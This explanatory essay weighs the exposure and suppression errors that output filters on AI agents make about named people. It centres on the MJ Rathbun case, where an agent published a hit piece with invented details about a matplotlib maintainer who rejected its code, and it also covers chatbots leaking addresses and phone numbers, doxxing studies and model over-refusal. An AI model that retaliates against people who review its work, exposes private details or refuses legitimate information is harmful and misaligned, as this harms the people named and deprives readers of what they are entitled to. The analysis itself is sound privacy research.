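# Public or private person? Weighing the two errors of output filters on AI agents

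## What does the filter decide about a named person, and how can it be wrong?

An output filter checks what an AI agent is about to publish or send. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can run commands, search the web, write posts and send messages, often with nobody watching. When the agent's draft names people, the filter must decide whether each is a public figure, whose conduct in some matters is a legitimate subject of public discussion, or a private person, whose details should stay out. It then lets the text through, removes parts of it, blocks it or refers it to a human. It can err by exposing a private person or by suppressing legitimate information about a public one. Newspaper editors have long made the same judgement by hand, but an agent can publish without an editor's review.

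### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. Matplotlib is the usual plotting library for Python, with about 130 million downloads a month, and its maintainers decide which proposed changes enter the code. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, writes that coding agents had brought a surge of weak contributions, and that the project had adopted a rule that a human who understands the change must take responsibility for any new code.

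The agent had proposed a small speed improvement that, by the agent's own measurement, cut a running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) notes that the proposal answered an issue tagged "Good first issue", a label that projects use for newcomers' tasks. Shambaugh closed the request. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, he has since said that the code was below standard and that he would have turned it down from anyone.

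According to the agent's own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), what followed took about two hours. The agent searched GitHub, which hosts the project, for Shambaugh's profile and past contributions. It found at least seven of his performance changes that had been accepted, compared one that gave a 25% speed-up with the 36% from its own change, and called the difference hypocrisy. It then wrote a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published it on its website and linked to it in a comment on the closed request. The agent listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons in its log.

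Shambaugh says the agent also searched the wider web for personal information about him, presented invented details as fact, and attributed his decision to insecurity. According to activity records he later analysed, the post went up eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous work. The agent posted an apology afterwards, but the attack stayed online.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later, and Shambaugh published the statement. The operator called the project a social experiment and claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before it was posted. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction to the post, the operator told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes the operator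 as apologizing if the experiment harmed Shambaugh. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post.

Nobody can verify this statement. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. Willison is sceptical, noting that prompting a bot to do such a thing is trivial. The answer matters less for designing a filter than for assigning blame, because in every version the text reached the public web without a check on how it treated the man it named. The nearest thing to a check was a line in the plain-English file that set the agent's personality: "Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The file line did not define what counts as private, or for whom.

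Shambaugh could be considered either a private or a public person. He held no office and was not paid for the work. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* introduces him as an engineer and volunteer, and The Decoder's report on his reaction says that targeted defamation of this kind used to be a concern only for public figures. But he could reject changes to widely used software and did so in a public thread, and the software's users have some claim to discuss how he used that power. He himself described the target of the attack as a "supply chain gatekeeper". The dispute has since made him much better known, but a filter would have had to judge him by his status on 11 February.

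He is probably best described as a limited-purpose public figure, someone who is public for one controversy or role and private in everything else. On that reading, the closed request and his record of accepted changes were fair subjects, but whatever the agent had found about him elsewhere was not. The invented details are a separate problem, because they were false whatever his status and a filter that sorts people into public and private does not check facts.

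### The steps of a filter

To stop or trim the post, a filter would have had to sit between the agent's draft and the commands that made it public. MJ Rathbun used two commands, one to upload to its website and one to comment on GitHub, so a filter that checked only the upload would have let the comment through. The filter works through four steps for each draft.

1. It finds the names, including handles such as @scottshambaugh. The web address of MJ Rathbun's post also contained Shambaugh's full name, which a filter that read only the body of the text would have left standing.
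2. It works out who each name refers to. Many people share a name, and the filter needs either the surrounding text or an outside source to tie the name to one of them.
3. It estimates the probability that this person is private for the matter under discussion.
4. It acts on the estimate. It publishes the passage, redacts it, blocks the whole draft or refers the case to a human.

Redacting a name may not hide the person. A filter could have replaced Shambaugh's name with "a matplotlib maintainer", but if the post still linked to the request he had closed, any reader could have found him with one click.

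Leaving aside the cases that go to a human, each named person ends up in one of four positions.

| | Filter treats the person as public | Filter treats the person as private |
|---|---|---|
| Person is private | Exposure error: their details, or accusations against them, go out | Correct: the details stay out |
| Person is public | Correct: legitimate information goes out | Suppression error: legitimate information stays out |

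The filter makes an exposure error when it treats a private person as public and lets their details, or accusations against them, appear. It makes a suppression error when it treats a public figure as private and withholds legitimate information about them. It can make both errors in a single draft, for example by removing a minister's name but leaving in the name of the clerk who complained about him.

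Mistakes in the early steps also lead to these outcomes. If the filter confuses a shopkeeper with a senator of the same name, the shopkeeper gets the senator's treatment. If it misses a name entirely, it never estimates that person's status and lets the name through, as it would a public figure's. For a private person, the effect is the same as if the filter had misjudged their status, but the fix is better name detection rather than better judgement of status.

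To use the table, someone also has to know which row a person belongs in. This is usually easy for a head of government or a hospital patient. For Shambaugh it is the point in dispute, and anyone who wants to count a filter's errors has to decide it first.

### OpenAI Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal information in text and masks it. It has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and it runs on a laptop. Anyone may download, use and retrain it. OpenAI claims in its announcement that the model is better able to distinguish public information that should stay from information that should be masked because it relates to a private individual, which is very nearly the judgement an agent's output filter needs to make.

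*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with eight labels: private person, private address, private email, private phone, private URL, private date, account number and secret (passwords and the like). The label "private_person" covers the name of a private person, including usernames and handles that identify someone in particular. The model reads the text in one pass and gives each token a probability for every label and for "background", meaning text to leave alone. It also distinguishes the beginning, inside and end of a labelled stretch. A decoder then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that "Ben" and "Morgan" are marked as a single name. Users can adjust the decoder to mark more or less text.

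The filter has no label for a public person. It should label a public figure's name as background, like verbs and punctuation. When it leaves a name unmarked, its user therefore cannot tell from the output whether the model classified the person as a public figure or missed the name. The model also doesn't look anyone up. It uses only the input text and what it learned in training, and it has no separate stage for the second step in the list above, tying a name to a particular person.

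The label policy is also fixed. A user cannot tell the released model at runtime to treat a mayor as public in a planning dispute and as private in a medical matter. De Bourcy and colleagues state that changing the policy requires further training. This makes limited-purpose public figures hard to label, since the same name would need different labels in different drafts, and the model would have to learn the difference from examples.

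OpenAI's headline result for Privacy Filter is a precision of 94.04% and a recall of 98.04% on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic texts in several languages ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information). Precision is the share of the tokens the filter marked that the dataset also marks, and recall is the share of the dataset's marked tokens that the filter found. OpenAI also reports 96.79% precision and 98.08% recall on a version of the dataset with corrected annotations.

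These are good scores, but they can't be used to answer the question in the table. To run the test, de Bourcy and colleagues had to translate the dataset's labels into their own, and they turned every name label (given names, last names, titles, usernames) into "private_person". The dataset has no label for a public figure's name, so a model could treat every person as private without losing points on those labels, and would gain none by recognising senators. The 98.04% also covers all eight labels together, including phone numbers and passwords.

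None of the other tests in the model card fills the gap. One measures the detection of passwords and keys in computer code. Another measures how much a nearby clue helps. The filter found 99.4% of the name tokens when a phrase before the name announced what it was, and 88.5% when there was no clue. A third refers to an account number or similar item by an alias defined earlier in the text, and recall drops as the definition gets further away. That result may matter for status too, since a long post can explain in its opening lines that someone is a judge and name her again forty paragraphs later, but the test did not measure this.

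The closest approach is a test on SPY, a synthetic set of legal questions and medical consultations. Its annotations mark only the details of the person asking the question, so a model has to tell that person from others. Before training on this rule, Privacy Filter had a precision of 41.4%, meaning that most of the details it marked were not marked in the dataset. De Bourcy and colleagues attribute this to the other people in the texts. Training on a tenth of the examples raised precision to 96.3%. The rule concerns who is speaking, not who is public, but the result suggests that a small model can learn to treat people differently when it has clear examples.

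OpenAI's model card mentions an internal version with separate labels for private and public information of the same type, such as a private address and an official state residence, but gives no results for it. For the released model, the card lists over-redaction of public entities as a known failure, particularly where the local context is ambiguous, but gives no frequency. In an agent's filter, this would be a suppression error.

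### Results on other text

Privacy Filter did much worse when researchers outside OpenAI tested it on less tidy text. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines a California law that requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a police report without names, mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. The researchers compared bc2, a tool they had built for this purpose, with general redaction software on 1,067 real reports from 88 jurisdictions. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the reports, Microsoft's older Presidio in 71.3%, OpenAI's GABRIEL (running on the much larger GPT-5.4) in 22.8%, and bc2 in 2.1%.

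A filter with a recall of 98% can still fail on two reports in three, partly because of how failures are counted. Walia and colleagues fail a whole report if a single name remains, and their reports can run to thousands of words. Suppose a filter catches each mention of a name with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of 50 mentions is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so it would miss at least one in 64% of such reports. Real misses are not independent, since a filter that misses an uncommon surname once will tend to miss it again, and 50 mentions per report is a guess, so the calculation shows only that the two figures can both be true. The stricter count is more useful for measuring exposure, because a post that masks a name nine times and prints it the tenth has still named the person.

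The study has limits as evidence about agents. It counts all personal names, so it would record a miss if Privacy Filter left a police officer's name in place because it classified the officer as a public official. The number of such misses is unknown. A language model did most of the checking, with a sample of human labels used to correct its bias. The tool that clearly performed best, bc2, is the researchers' own, and they improved it using the same reports. It also has an easier task than an agent's filter, since it removes every name and doesn't have to determine who is public.

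*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. The benchmark consists of 200 hand-annotated documents, such as emails, legal papers and medical records, most of them seeded from real sources. It is based on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that the same information may be harmless in one setting and a violation in another, depending on who holds it and why. For example, a phone number may be harmless in a public directory but a violation in a medical file. The annotators therefore marked some items as mandatory to redact and others as contextual, meaning that the document alone is not enough to decide whether to redact them.

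The benchmark's measure, the R-Score, is roughly

R-Score = mandatory items covered ÷ (all mandatory items + penalties for messy redaction of contextual items + penalties for redacting anything else)

with partial credit for partial coverage. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, level with the best of the older models of its general type. Large frontier models, working through file-editing tools, averaged 0.71. That is a fairer picture of performance on realistic documents than the 96% range, though the two scales are not comparable point for point.

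Even this score does not test whether a model can tell public from private. A model normally gains no points for redacting a contextual item and loses none for leaving it alone. It loses points only if it redacts the item with imprecise boundaries. Brynjólfsson and colleagues chose this design deliberately, and a study with 85 participants supports it. People redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone, but redacted contextual items only 47.7% of the time. Some participants redacted nearly all of the contextual items, and others hardly any.

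Many of those items were not names, so the figure doesn't estimate how people would divide over Shambaugh. But it does point to a difficulty in testing any filter's public/private judgement. If sensible people disagree on the hard cases, a benchmark has to either impose one group's answer, as PII-Masking-300k in effect does by treating everybody as private, or leave those cases unscored, as RedactionBench does.

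### Data minimisation and publication

OpenAI built Privacy Filter for data minimisation, which means keeping no more personal data than a task needs. Its intended uses include cleaning text before a company stores it, searches it or trains a model on it, and removing names from support transcripts and logs. Nothing in it is specific to agents, so it would be unfair to hold it to a standard that OpenAI does not claim it meets. Masking a prime minister's name usually does little harm in a customer-service log, but in a post about the prime minister's expenses it hides who the post is about.

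Privacy Filter also divides the work differently. De Bourcy and colleagues describe the model as finding candidate passages, while "the surrounding system decides" whether to mask them, replace them, raise an alert or send them for review. A developer who put Privacy Filter in front of an agent's publishing commands would have the first step of the list above and a rough, unmeasured version of the third. They would still need a way to establish who a name refers to, an estimate of that person's status in the matter at hand, and a rule for acting on that estimate. They could also easily treat whatever the filter leaves unmarked as safe to release, which De Bourcy and colleagues identify as a misuse.

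## What happens to a private person whom the filter treats as public?

An exposure error does harm only when somebody acts on what the filter let through. If a private person's address appears in a post that nobody reads, that person may never know. Once a search engine indexes the page, anyone who looks up the name can find the address, including an employer or a former partner. Strangers may call or write. If the post also accuses the person of something, some strangers will be angry, and a few may make threats or turn up at the door. The person may then have to change their number, defend themselves at work or move house.

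The harm depends partly on what the post contains. Correct contact details let strangers reach the person, which can be a nuisance even when nobody means any harm. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight unwanted contacts in three months from customers of pharmacies and other businesses, because the two chatbots had given out his personal number as the businesses' own. Hostile strangers can do much worse. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) writes that abusers have for decades used data brokers, which collect and sell personal details, to find people they then stalked, assaulted or murdered.

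Disclosing a true but private fact, such as an illness or a sexual orientation, can harm the victim through relatives or colleagues, who don't need an address to find them. The victim can't change the fact, and a publisher can't correct it because it is true.

A person who is falsely accused can at least deny it, but the denial only helps if it reaches the people who read the accusation. A post that combines an accusation with an address is more dangerous than either alone, because it gives readers a reason to be angry at someone and tells them where to find that person.

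### How readily chatbots give out addresses and phone numbers

In late 2025 the technology site Futurism tested Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Prompts could be as short as a name and the word "address". Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that ten queries produced the person's correct current home address, seven an outdated one and four a correct workplace. In a dozen cases Grok gave details of other people, often in lists of people with similar names. It flatly refused once. These counts total 34 for 33 names, so they must overlap. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry titled *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*, dated 5 December 2025.

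Grok often added information that the reporters had not asked for, such as phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives. One answer named several of a person's children. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests. xAI's terms of service forbade users to violate anyone's privacy, but according to Dupré, the company's list of harmful requests that Grok's filters should reject did not specifically include requests for personal information.

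Ten out of 33 is 30%, but this is a rough estimate. Dupré does not say how Futurism chose the names, and even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. The wrong answers also matter for estimating harm, because someone who looks for a person at an outdated address will find whoever lives there now.

Tests in May 2026 had different results. Eileen Guo had reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out real phone numbers. A software developer in Israel, for example, started getting customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, notes that her article also covered research by Yael Eiger and two collaborators. Novak (2026) then asked several chatbots for his own contact details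 for the Gizmodo article *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*. Grok refused to give his number even when he claimed that it was a matter of life and death. Claude, Perplexity and Gemini also refused, although Perplexity gave out his username on the messaging service Signal. ChatGPT gave a real but old phone number and address, apparently from a PDF of a records request that he had sent to a US agency in 2016. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

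Grok did worst in December and refused in May, while ChatGPT did the reverse. xAI may have fixed the problem, since companies update their chatbots often, but the tests also differed. Futurism asked for the home addresses of 33 people unknown to the public, while Novak asked mainly for one journalist's phone number. Neither result supports a ranking of the products, but together they suggest that developers can't assume a model that refused last winter will refuse now.

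A refusal may also achieve little. When Sherman asked Gemini and ChatGPT for "someone's home address", without naming anybody, both declined. When he asked where else he could find one, Gemini listed people-search sites by name. ChatGPT described the types of source, then named ten brokers in response to a third question.

All these testers asked for the details outright, so the chatbot had an obvious request to refuse. An agent may look up a person as one step in another task, as MJ Rathbun apparently did. In that case, a check on the finished draft may be the first to compare the agent's findings with a privacy rule.

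### What a model associates with an ordinary name

The chatbots in these tests could search the web or draw on documents. A model may also have learned personal details in training and could then add them to a draft without looking anything up. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), concluded that attackers could not easily extract a specific email address or phone number from a name alone, though the models did better when the name and the address had often appeared together.

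Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of facts in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, using LMP2, a browser tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name. Of their 458 participants, all EU residents, 155 only answered a survey. The other 303 chose features to test on GPT-4o and marked the model's guesses as right or wrong. The model was at least 60% accurate on 11 of the 50 features.

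Most of the 11 features would not help a stalker. They include sex, native language, eye colour, hair colour and the number of people the participant had killed. GPT-4o got that number right for seven of eight participants, presumably by guessing zero. GPT-4o was much worse at contact details and other identifying facts. It named the right place of residence for 7 of 24 participants and the right date of birth for 2 of 44. It got none of four phone numbers and none of nine medical conditions right.

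The method also gave the model some help. LMP2 showed it sentences that stopped two characters into the last word and measured which completions the model produced most consistently. Those two characters came from the true answer in some cases and were random in others. A real draft would contain no such fragment. However, the participants supplied only their names, and an agent would often also know someone's employer or town.

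Sexual orientation is the worrying item on the list, with about 83% accuracy. Most people are heterosexual, so a model could score well by always guessing that. Staufer and colleagues doubt that this explains their results as a whole, because accuracy stayed high for less common traits such as blue eyes. They also stress that one cannot tell from a correct answer whether the model memorised a record, inferred the trait from the name or guessed. One clue is that GPT-4o was correct for 60.8% of the features that participants had made visible online and 32.2% of the others, according to a report by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) on the group's longer paper, *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026).

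An agent's guesses about people may be a bigger problem for an output filter than the facts it has memorized. If an agent writes that a named private person is gay, it has either revealed a private fact or made a false claim, and the filter cannot determine which from the sentence. Either case is a reason to withhold it.

### Facts that were already public

A developer might reply that the agent only repeats what anyone could have found. Many of the addresses in the Grok test probably came from people-search sites, and the screenshots show some credited to a data broker. Novak recalls that American cities once distributed a book listing nearly everybody's phone number and address, and that people found it normal. If publishing these details was harmless then, it is fair to ask what has changed.

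One change is that strangers need less effort to find the person's records. Sherman compares a paper record in a government filing cabinet with the same record on a broker's site. A stranger who wants the paper copy has to know roughly where the person lives, visit the right office and perhaps wait, while the site requires only a name and a few dollars. The record is public in both places, but far fewer people will ever see the paper copy.

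An agent can also link facts that were harmless separately. Suppose a runner's name and town appear in a race result, her employer in a conference programme, her street in a property register and her daughter's school in a team photograph. An agent that combines these facts tells readers where to find her family on a weekday afternoon, which none of the sources does alone. A filter that only checks whether each item is already online would pass them all. Under contextual integrity, the theory behind RedactionBench, linking them can be a violation even though each was public.

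Dupré saw this ability in Grok, which seemed to match entries in crowded databases against social media profiles, workplace sites and school records. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested it more directly. The researchers used a language model to remove direct identifiers, such as personal links and account names, from online profiles whose owners they knew, but left in broader facts such as institutions and interests. Agents with web search could still re-identify profiles without human help. Removing a person's links as well as their name may therefore not hide them.

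The defence has some merit. In *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (2017), Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues found that people could already pay a service as little as five US dollars to compile a file on someone. If an address is the first search result for a name, one more copy adds little risk. The filter's decision should therefore depend on how much easier the draft makes it to find or hurt the person. That difference can be large when the draft collects several facts, and larger still when the same page gives readers a reason to be angry.

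### Studies of doxxing victims

Doxxing means publishing someone's identifying or contact details without consent, often so that others can harass them. It is the closest thing to an exposure error that researchers have studied at scale, though unlike such an error, it is usually meant to do harm.

Snyder and colleagues made the first large quantitative study of doxing. Over about thirteen weeks in 2016 and early 2017, they collected more than 1.7 million text files from Pastebin, 4chan and 8chan, where people often posted doxes. Their classifier identified about 0.3% of the files as doxes. They extracted the social media accounts named in those files and recorded whether each account was public, private or gone on the day the dox appeared, four times in the following week and weekly after that.

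Accounts named in a dox were more likely to close than typical accounts. The effect was weaker after social networks introduced new measures against abuse. Other things may also have changed during those months, but the result suggests that the damage from exposure depends partly on how platforms respond.

Account closure is an indirect measure of harm, because people may close an account as a precaution or keep it open while receiving threats by phone. It also misses harm at work or at home. *Automated Detection of Doxing on Twitter* (2022) warns that victims may lose their jobs, but the warning does not include a count of how many do.

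Where the attackers gave a reason, it was usually justice or revenge. *Why They Dox*, NYU Tandon's summary of the research, puts competition and politics at just over 1% each. Many people who publish these files apparently believe the victim deserves it. An agent's post accusing a private person of wrongdoing could give many readers the same belief at once.

Snyder and colleagues also found that doxes targeted men more often than women, but Sherman writes that the violence data brokers make possible falls mainly on women. Both can be true, because Snyder's 2017 figure counts files on a few websites, while Sherman is concerned with stalking and abuse, where an attacker may look up an address and never post it. Anderson's *Doxxed* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 victims and describes public shaming, damage to reputation and a loss of control over personal information, with strongly gendered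 effects. The interviews can show what these harms are like for victims, but not how common they are.

Recent surveys have much larger samples and broader questions. The data-removal company Incogni (2026) and the National Organization for Women surveyed 10,000 American women in January 2026. SecurityBrief US's *One in four US women face rising tide of online abuse* (2026) reports that 27% had experienced online abuse or harassment. That category includes bullying on social media, which requires no leaked address, so the figure does not measure doxxing. Incogni also has a commercial interest in public concern about exposed data.

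*Who Is At Risk?* (Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, asked 5,001 American adults in December 2023 and January 2024 whether they had ever experienced any of ten kinds of attack, including a leak of private information. Someone whose details were exposed in a company's data breach might well report such a leak, even though nobody had targeted them specifically.

In the older surveys that Heung and colleagues review, the measured rate of harassment depends heavily on how it is defined. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 25% of American adults had faced severe online harassment, which included physical threats, stalking, and sustained or sexual harassment. A survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 1.5% of people aged 16 or over were victims of stalking. Neither figure measures the chance that a particular exposure leads to harassment,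 which someone setting a filter would want to know.

### Why the cost falls on one person

When an agent publishes a private person's details, each reader may gain a little information or amusement, but nearly all the harm falls on that person, who usually did nothing to invite the attention. Even people who are well known locally may not have sought a wider audience. Heung and colleagues found that some respondents considered themselves prominent because of a visible role in a small community, such as "neighborhood nurse" in a rural area. A filter could easily wrongly classify such a person as public because local news mentions them often.

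A private person also has few ways to answer. Journalists picked up Shambaugh's detailed reply, and many readers learned of the attack through his account. Somebody without an audience has to choose between silence and a denial that draws more attention to the accusation. Practical remedies also cost money. Nearly half of the respondents to Heung and colleagues' survey described themselves as short of resources, and this group was more likely to have experienced four of the common attacks. After a threat, a household without savings may have to stay at an address that has been made public.

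Taking down the original post does not remove the copies. In Snyder and colleagues' data, about 18% of the doxes repeated an earlier file or targeted someone who had already been doxed. Novak's old address reappeared ten years after he put it on a form. An editor who wrongly withheld a passage can still publish it later, though perhaps too late to be useful. Exposure is harder to undo, which is one reason to weigh the two errors differently.

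Severe outcomes are probably rare, but they can account for most of the total harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 exposures lead to nothing, 95 lead to nuisance calls that count as 1 unit of harm each, and 5 lead to an assault or a forced move that counts as 1,000 units each.

Average cost = (900 × 0 + 95 × 1 + 5 × 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 5.1

The typical exposure in this example does no harm, but the average harm is about five times that of a nuisance call, and the five severe cases account for 98% of the total. With ten severe cases instead of five, the average would nearly double. A developer who judged the filter by its typical error would conclude that exposure hardly matters.

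### Exposures that cause no measurable harm

The main argument against strict filtering comes from the same example. If nine exposures in ten have no effect, a filter that treats each one as a disaster will withhold a lot of text to prevent very little harm. Some evidence supports this view. Participants in the LMP2 studies did not regard 87% of the model's outputs as privacy violations. According to PPC Land, they objected to only 5% of even the correct outputs, and their most common reaction was neutral. Novak was more amused than alarmed to see his old address.

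These reactions, however, come from mild conditions. The LMP2 participants chose what to test, and fewer than 3% picked phone number or medical condition, although people in the group's earlier survey had named these among their greatest worries. They also saw the results on their own screens, with no angry readers involved. Even so, 72% wanted to be able to erase or correct what the model produced about them, so people can want control over future disclosures even when a particular one doesn't trouble them.

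The evidence of severe harm has the opposite bias, because Anderson interviewed people who had suffered and Sherman writes about cases that ended in violence. Snyder and colleagues followed the targets of deliberate attacks, who probably fare worse than someone whose phone number accidentally ends up in an agent's summary of a meeting. The Spanish engineer's eight unwanted contacts may be a better guide to that kind of leak, while the doxxing studies are closer to a post like MJ Rathbun's.

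The available data show that AI systems have given strangers the current home addresses of private people, and that exposure sometimes precedes serious harm, but not how often it does. A small study could get the answer badly wrong. If 0.5% of exposures end severely, as in the example above, a study of 200 exposed people has a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of including no severe case. The estimated average harm would then be about 0.1 instead of 5.1. For a useful estimate, researchers would need to follow thousands of exposed people, including those who never complained, and compare them with similar people whose details had stayed private.

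## What is lost when a powerful person is treated as private?

Suppose an agent working for a residents' group reads a town's published contracts and finds that the head of the roads department has given four of them to her brother's firm. Few texts outside the town mention her, so the filter classifies her as private and blocks the agent's draft about the contracts. The block does her no harm, but it harms the residents without their knowing, because they go on paying for the contracts.

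This assumes the draft was right. If the agent had invented the brother, blocking the draft would have been a good result, though an accidental one. A suppression error does harm only when the information is true and readers have a legitimate use for it.

### Blocked, trimmed and unwritten reports

Blocking the draft keeps the whole report from readers, while redacting the name does less damage. If the residents read that "a town official" gave contracts to a relative, they know enough to ask questions, but not whom to ask. Anyone who later searches for the official's name won't find the report. The phrase also puts every other official in the town under suspicion.

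*Freedom of expression and 'right to be forgotten' cases in the Netherlands* (2025) describes a Dutch appeal case about Arthur van M, whom a lower court had convicted of a serious crime. The web pages in dispute gave only his initials, and the appeal court reasoned that people who searched for his full name could not be sure whether the pages referred to him or to somebody else. That doubt gives a convicted man some protection, but when the pages are about an official's conduct in office, it leaves the public unsure which official they describe.

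A filter may also leave the name in place and remove the fact. "The head of roads has faced questions about procurement" is true but tells the reader almost nothing, and a reader who sees only the softened version can't tell that there was a stronger one. Language models can also soften claims without any filter. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave three models passages on the positions of German and Dutch parties and asked where each party stood. The models were mostly accurate when the evidence was clear, but they toned down the parties' language. The test covered party programmes, not accusations against individuals.

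Some reports are never written, since a writer whose drafts about officials keep getting blocked may give up on the subject. The threat of a lawsuit can discourage writers in the same way, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A filter can do this even if writers are able to get round it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research into Chinese censorship, which found that making information harder to get deters many people, even when determined ones can still reach it.

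An agent can also end up avoiding officials if a filter keeps blocking its drafts about them. The agent MJ Rathbun kept a log of lessons from its work. An agent with a similar log might record that drafts naming officials fail, then leave officials out of the next draft. Its developer might also tell it to leave them out after enough failed runs. This loss is the hardest to measure, because there is no blocked draft to count.

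### Why few people complain

A private person whose address has appeared online may find out quickly and has good reason to complain. The harm from a suppression error is spread across many more people. If a town of 50,000 people overpays for its roads contracts by $500,000, each resident loses $10. The residents don't know where the money went, and few would write a letter about $10 even if they did.

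Hardly anyone else knows when a filter withholds something, either. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who gets a refusal sees it. When an agent runs unattended, there may be no user to see it. ChatGPT once would not print a handful of names, and people noticed because its replies broke off with an error. Users get no such sign when a filter quietly rewrites a sentence.

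A developer who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about exposure. If the developer tightens the filter after each complaint, the filter will withhold more and more, and few people will ask the developer to loosen it. Legal liability can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues cite legal scholars who predict that companies will remove too much when the law punishes them only for what they let through.

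The same caution can enter through a model's instructions. *Beyond Refusal* (2026), a paper on sensitive information in model outputs, includes a prompt that instructs a model to state only facts in which it has at least 80% confidence, and to avoid views that harm a person's or organisation's reputation unless it can cite highly credible evidence. The prompt covers public figures, governments and private individuals. It also calls for clear and accurate explanations, but its safety rules override everything else. These precautions against false accusations are sensible, but they also mean that a model in doubt about a minister's expenses should treat them much as it would treat a neighbour's.

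### Refusals and omissions about political figures

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested how 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia responded to requests about 2,371 political figures, including politicians, diplomats, activists and military personnel. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the name, in each of the six official languages of the United Nations that the model supported. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. Another 8.8% did not match the person's Wikipedia page, and the study set them aside as hallucinations.

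Noels and colleagues put the questions from an earlier dataset to Google's Gemini again, with its safety filters at the default setting, which ordinary users get. Gemini refused clearly more often than it had in the earlier dataset, which was collected with nearly all the filters off. It refused most often when asked about people born in the United States and other developed countries. Many of these refusals were error messages, which probably came from a separate filter rather than from the model's own training. However, the two sets of answers also came from different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole gap.

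A refusal in this study does not always mean that a model held something back. The study counted Gemini's answer about Michael Collins as a refusal because it said the name could mean an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut. For an output filter, that would be a failure to identify the person, or perhaps a sensible question. Other models wrote that they lacked information about the person, and Noels and colleagues could not always tell ignorance from caution. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's answer about the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, which said it could not answer because it was designed to be "helpful and harmless". Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, also stress how hard it is to separate safety refusals from political censorship.

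Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions, which are closer to the trimmed report. They had another language model check whether each description linked the person to any of a list of internationally recognised crimes, from genocide to corruption. They counted an omission when a model left out a crime that at least 80% of the models giving a valid description mentioned. In English, GPT-4o omitted at least one such crime for 9% of the 310 figures from the "other developed countries" group to whom the rule applied. Claude, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to omit more, but their answers were also shorter and so had less room for detail. Because the method compares models with each other, it would not count a crime as missing if most of them left it out.

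The study used models from 2024 and did not test whether a model can tell public people from private ones, so the 3.3% can't serve as an error rate for a filter. Everyone in it was famous enough to have a Wikipedia article in all six languages. A model that describes a head of state freely might still classify the roads official as private, and that is probably the more common suppression error.

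### Newer tests

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) gave models finished text, which is closer to an output filter's task. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and repeated the test over the summer of 2025. They also submitted the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate program that flags harmful text.

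GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused about 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and the moderation endpoint flagged 2.4%. These rates are low, but the pages were encyclopedia articles that anyone could read, so nearly every refusal withheld something legitimate.

Some of the refusals resemble what an overcautious output filter might do. One model refused to repeat the article on the "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault, because it "contains allegations about real individuals that could be defamatory", and offered a neutral overview instead. The moderation endpoint classified as violent both a text on the misconduct allegations against the musician Sean Combs and a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Neither problem came from mistaking a famous man for a private one, so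 a filter that classifies a public figure correctly can still suppress a report about that person if another rule blocks the text first.

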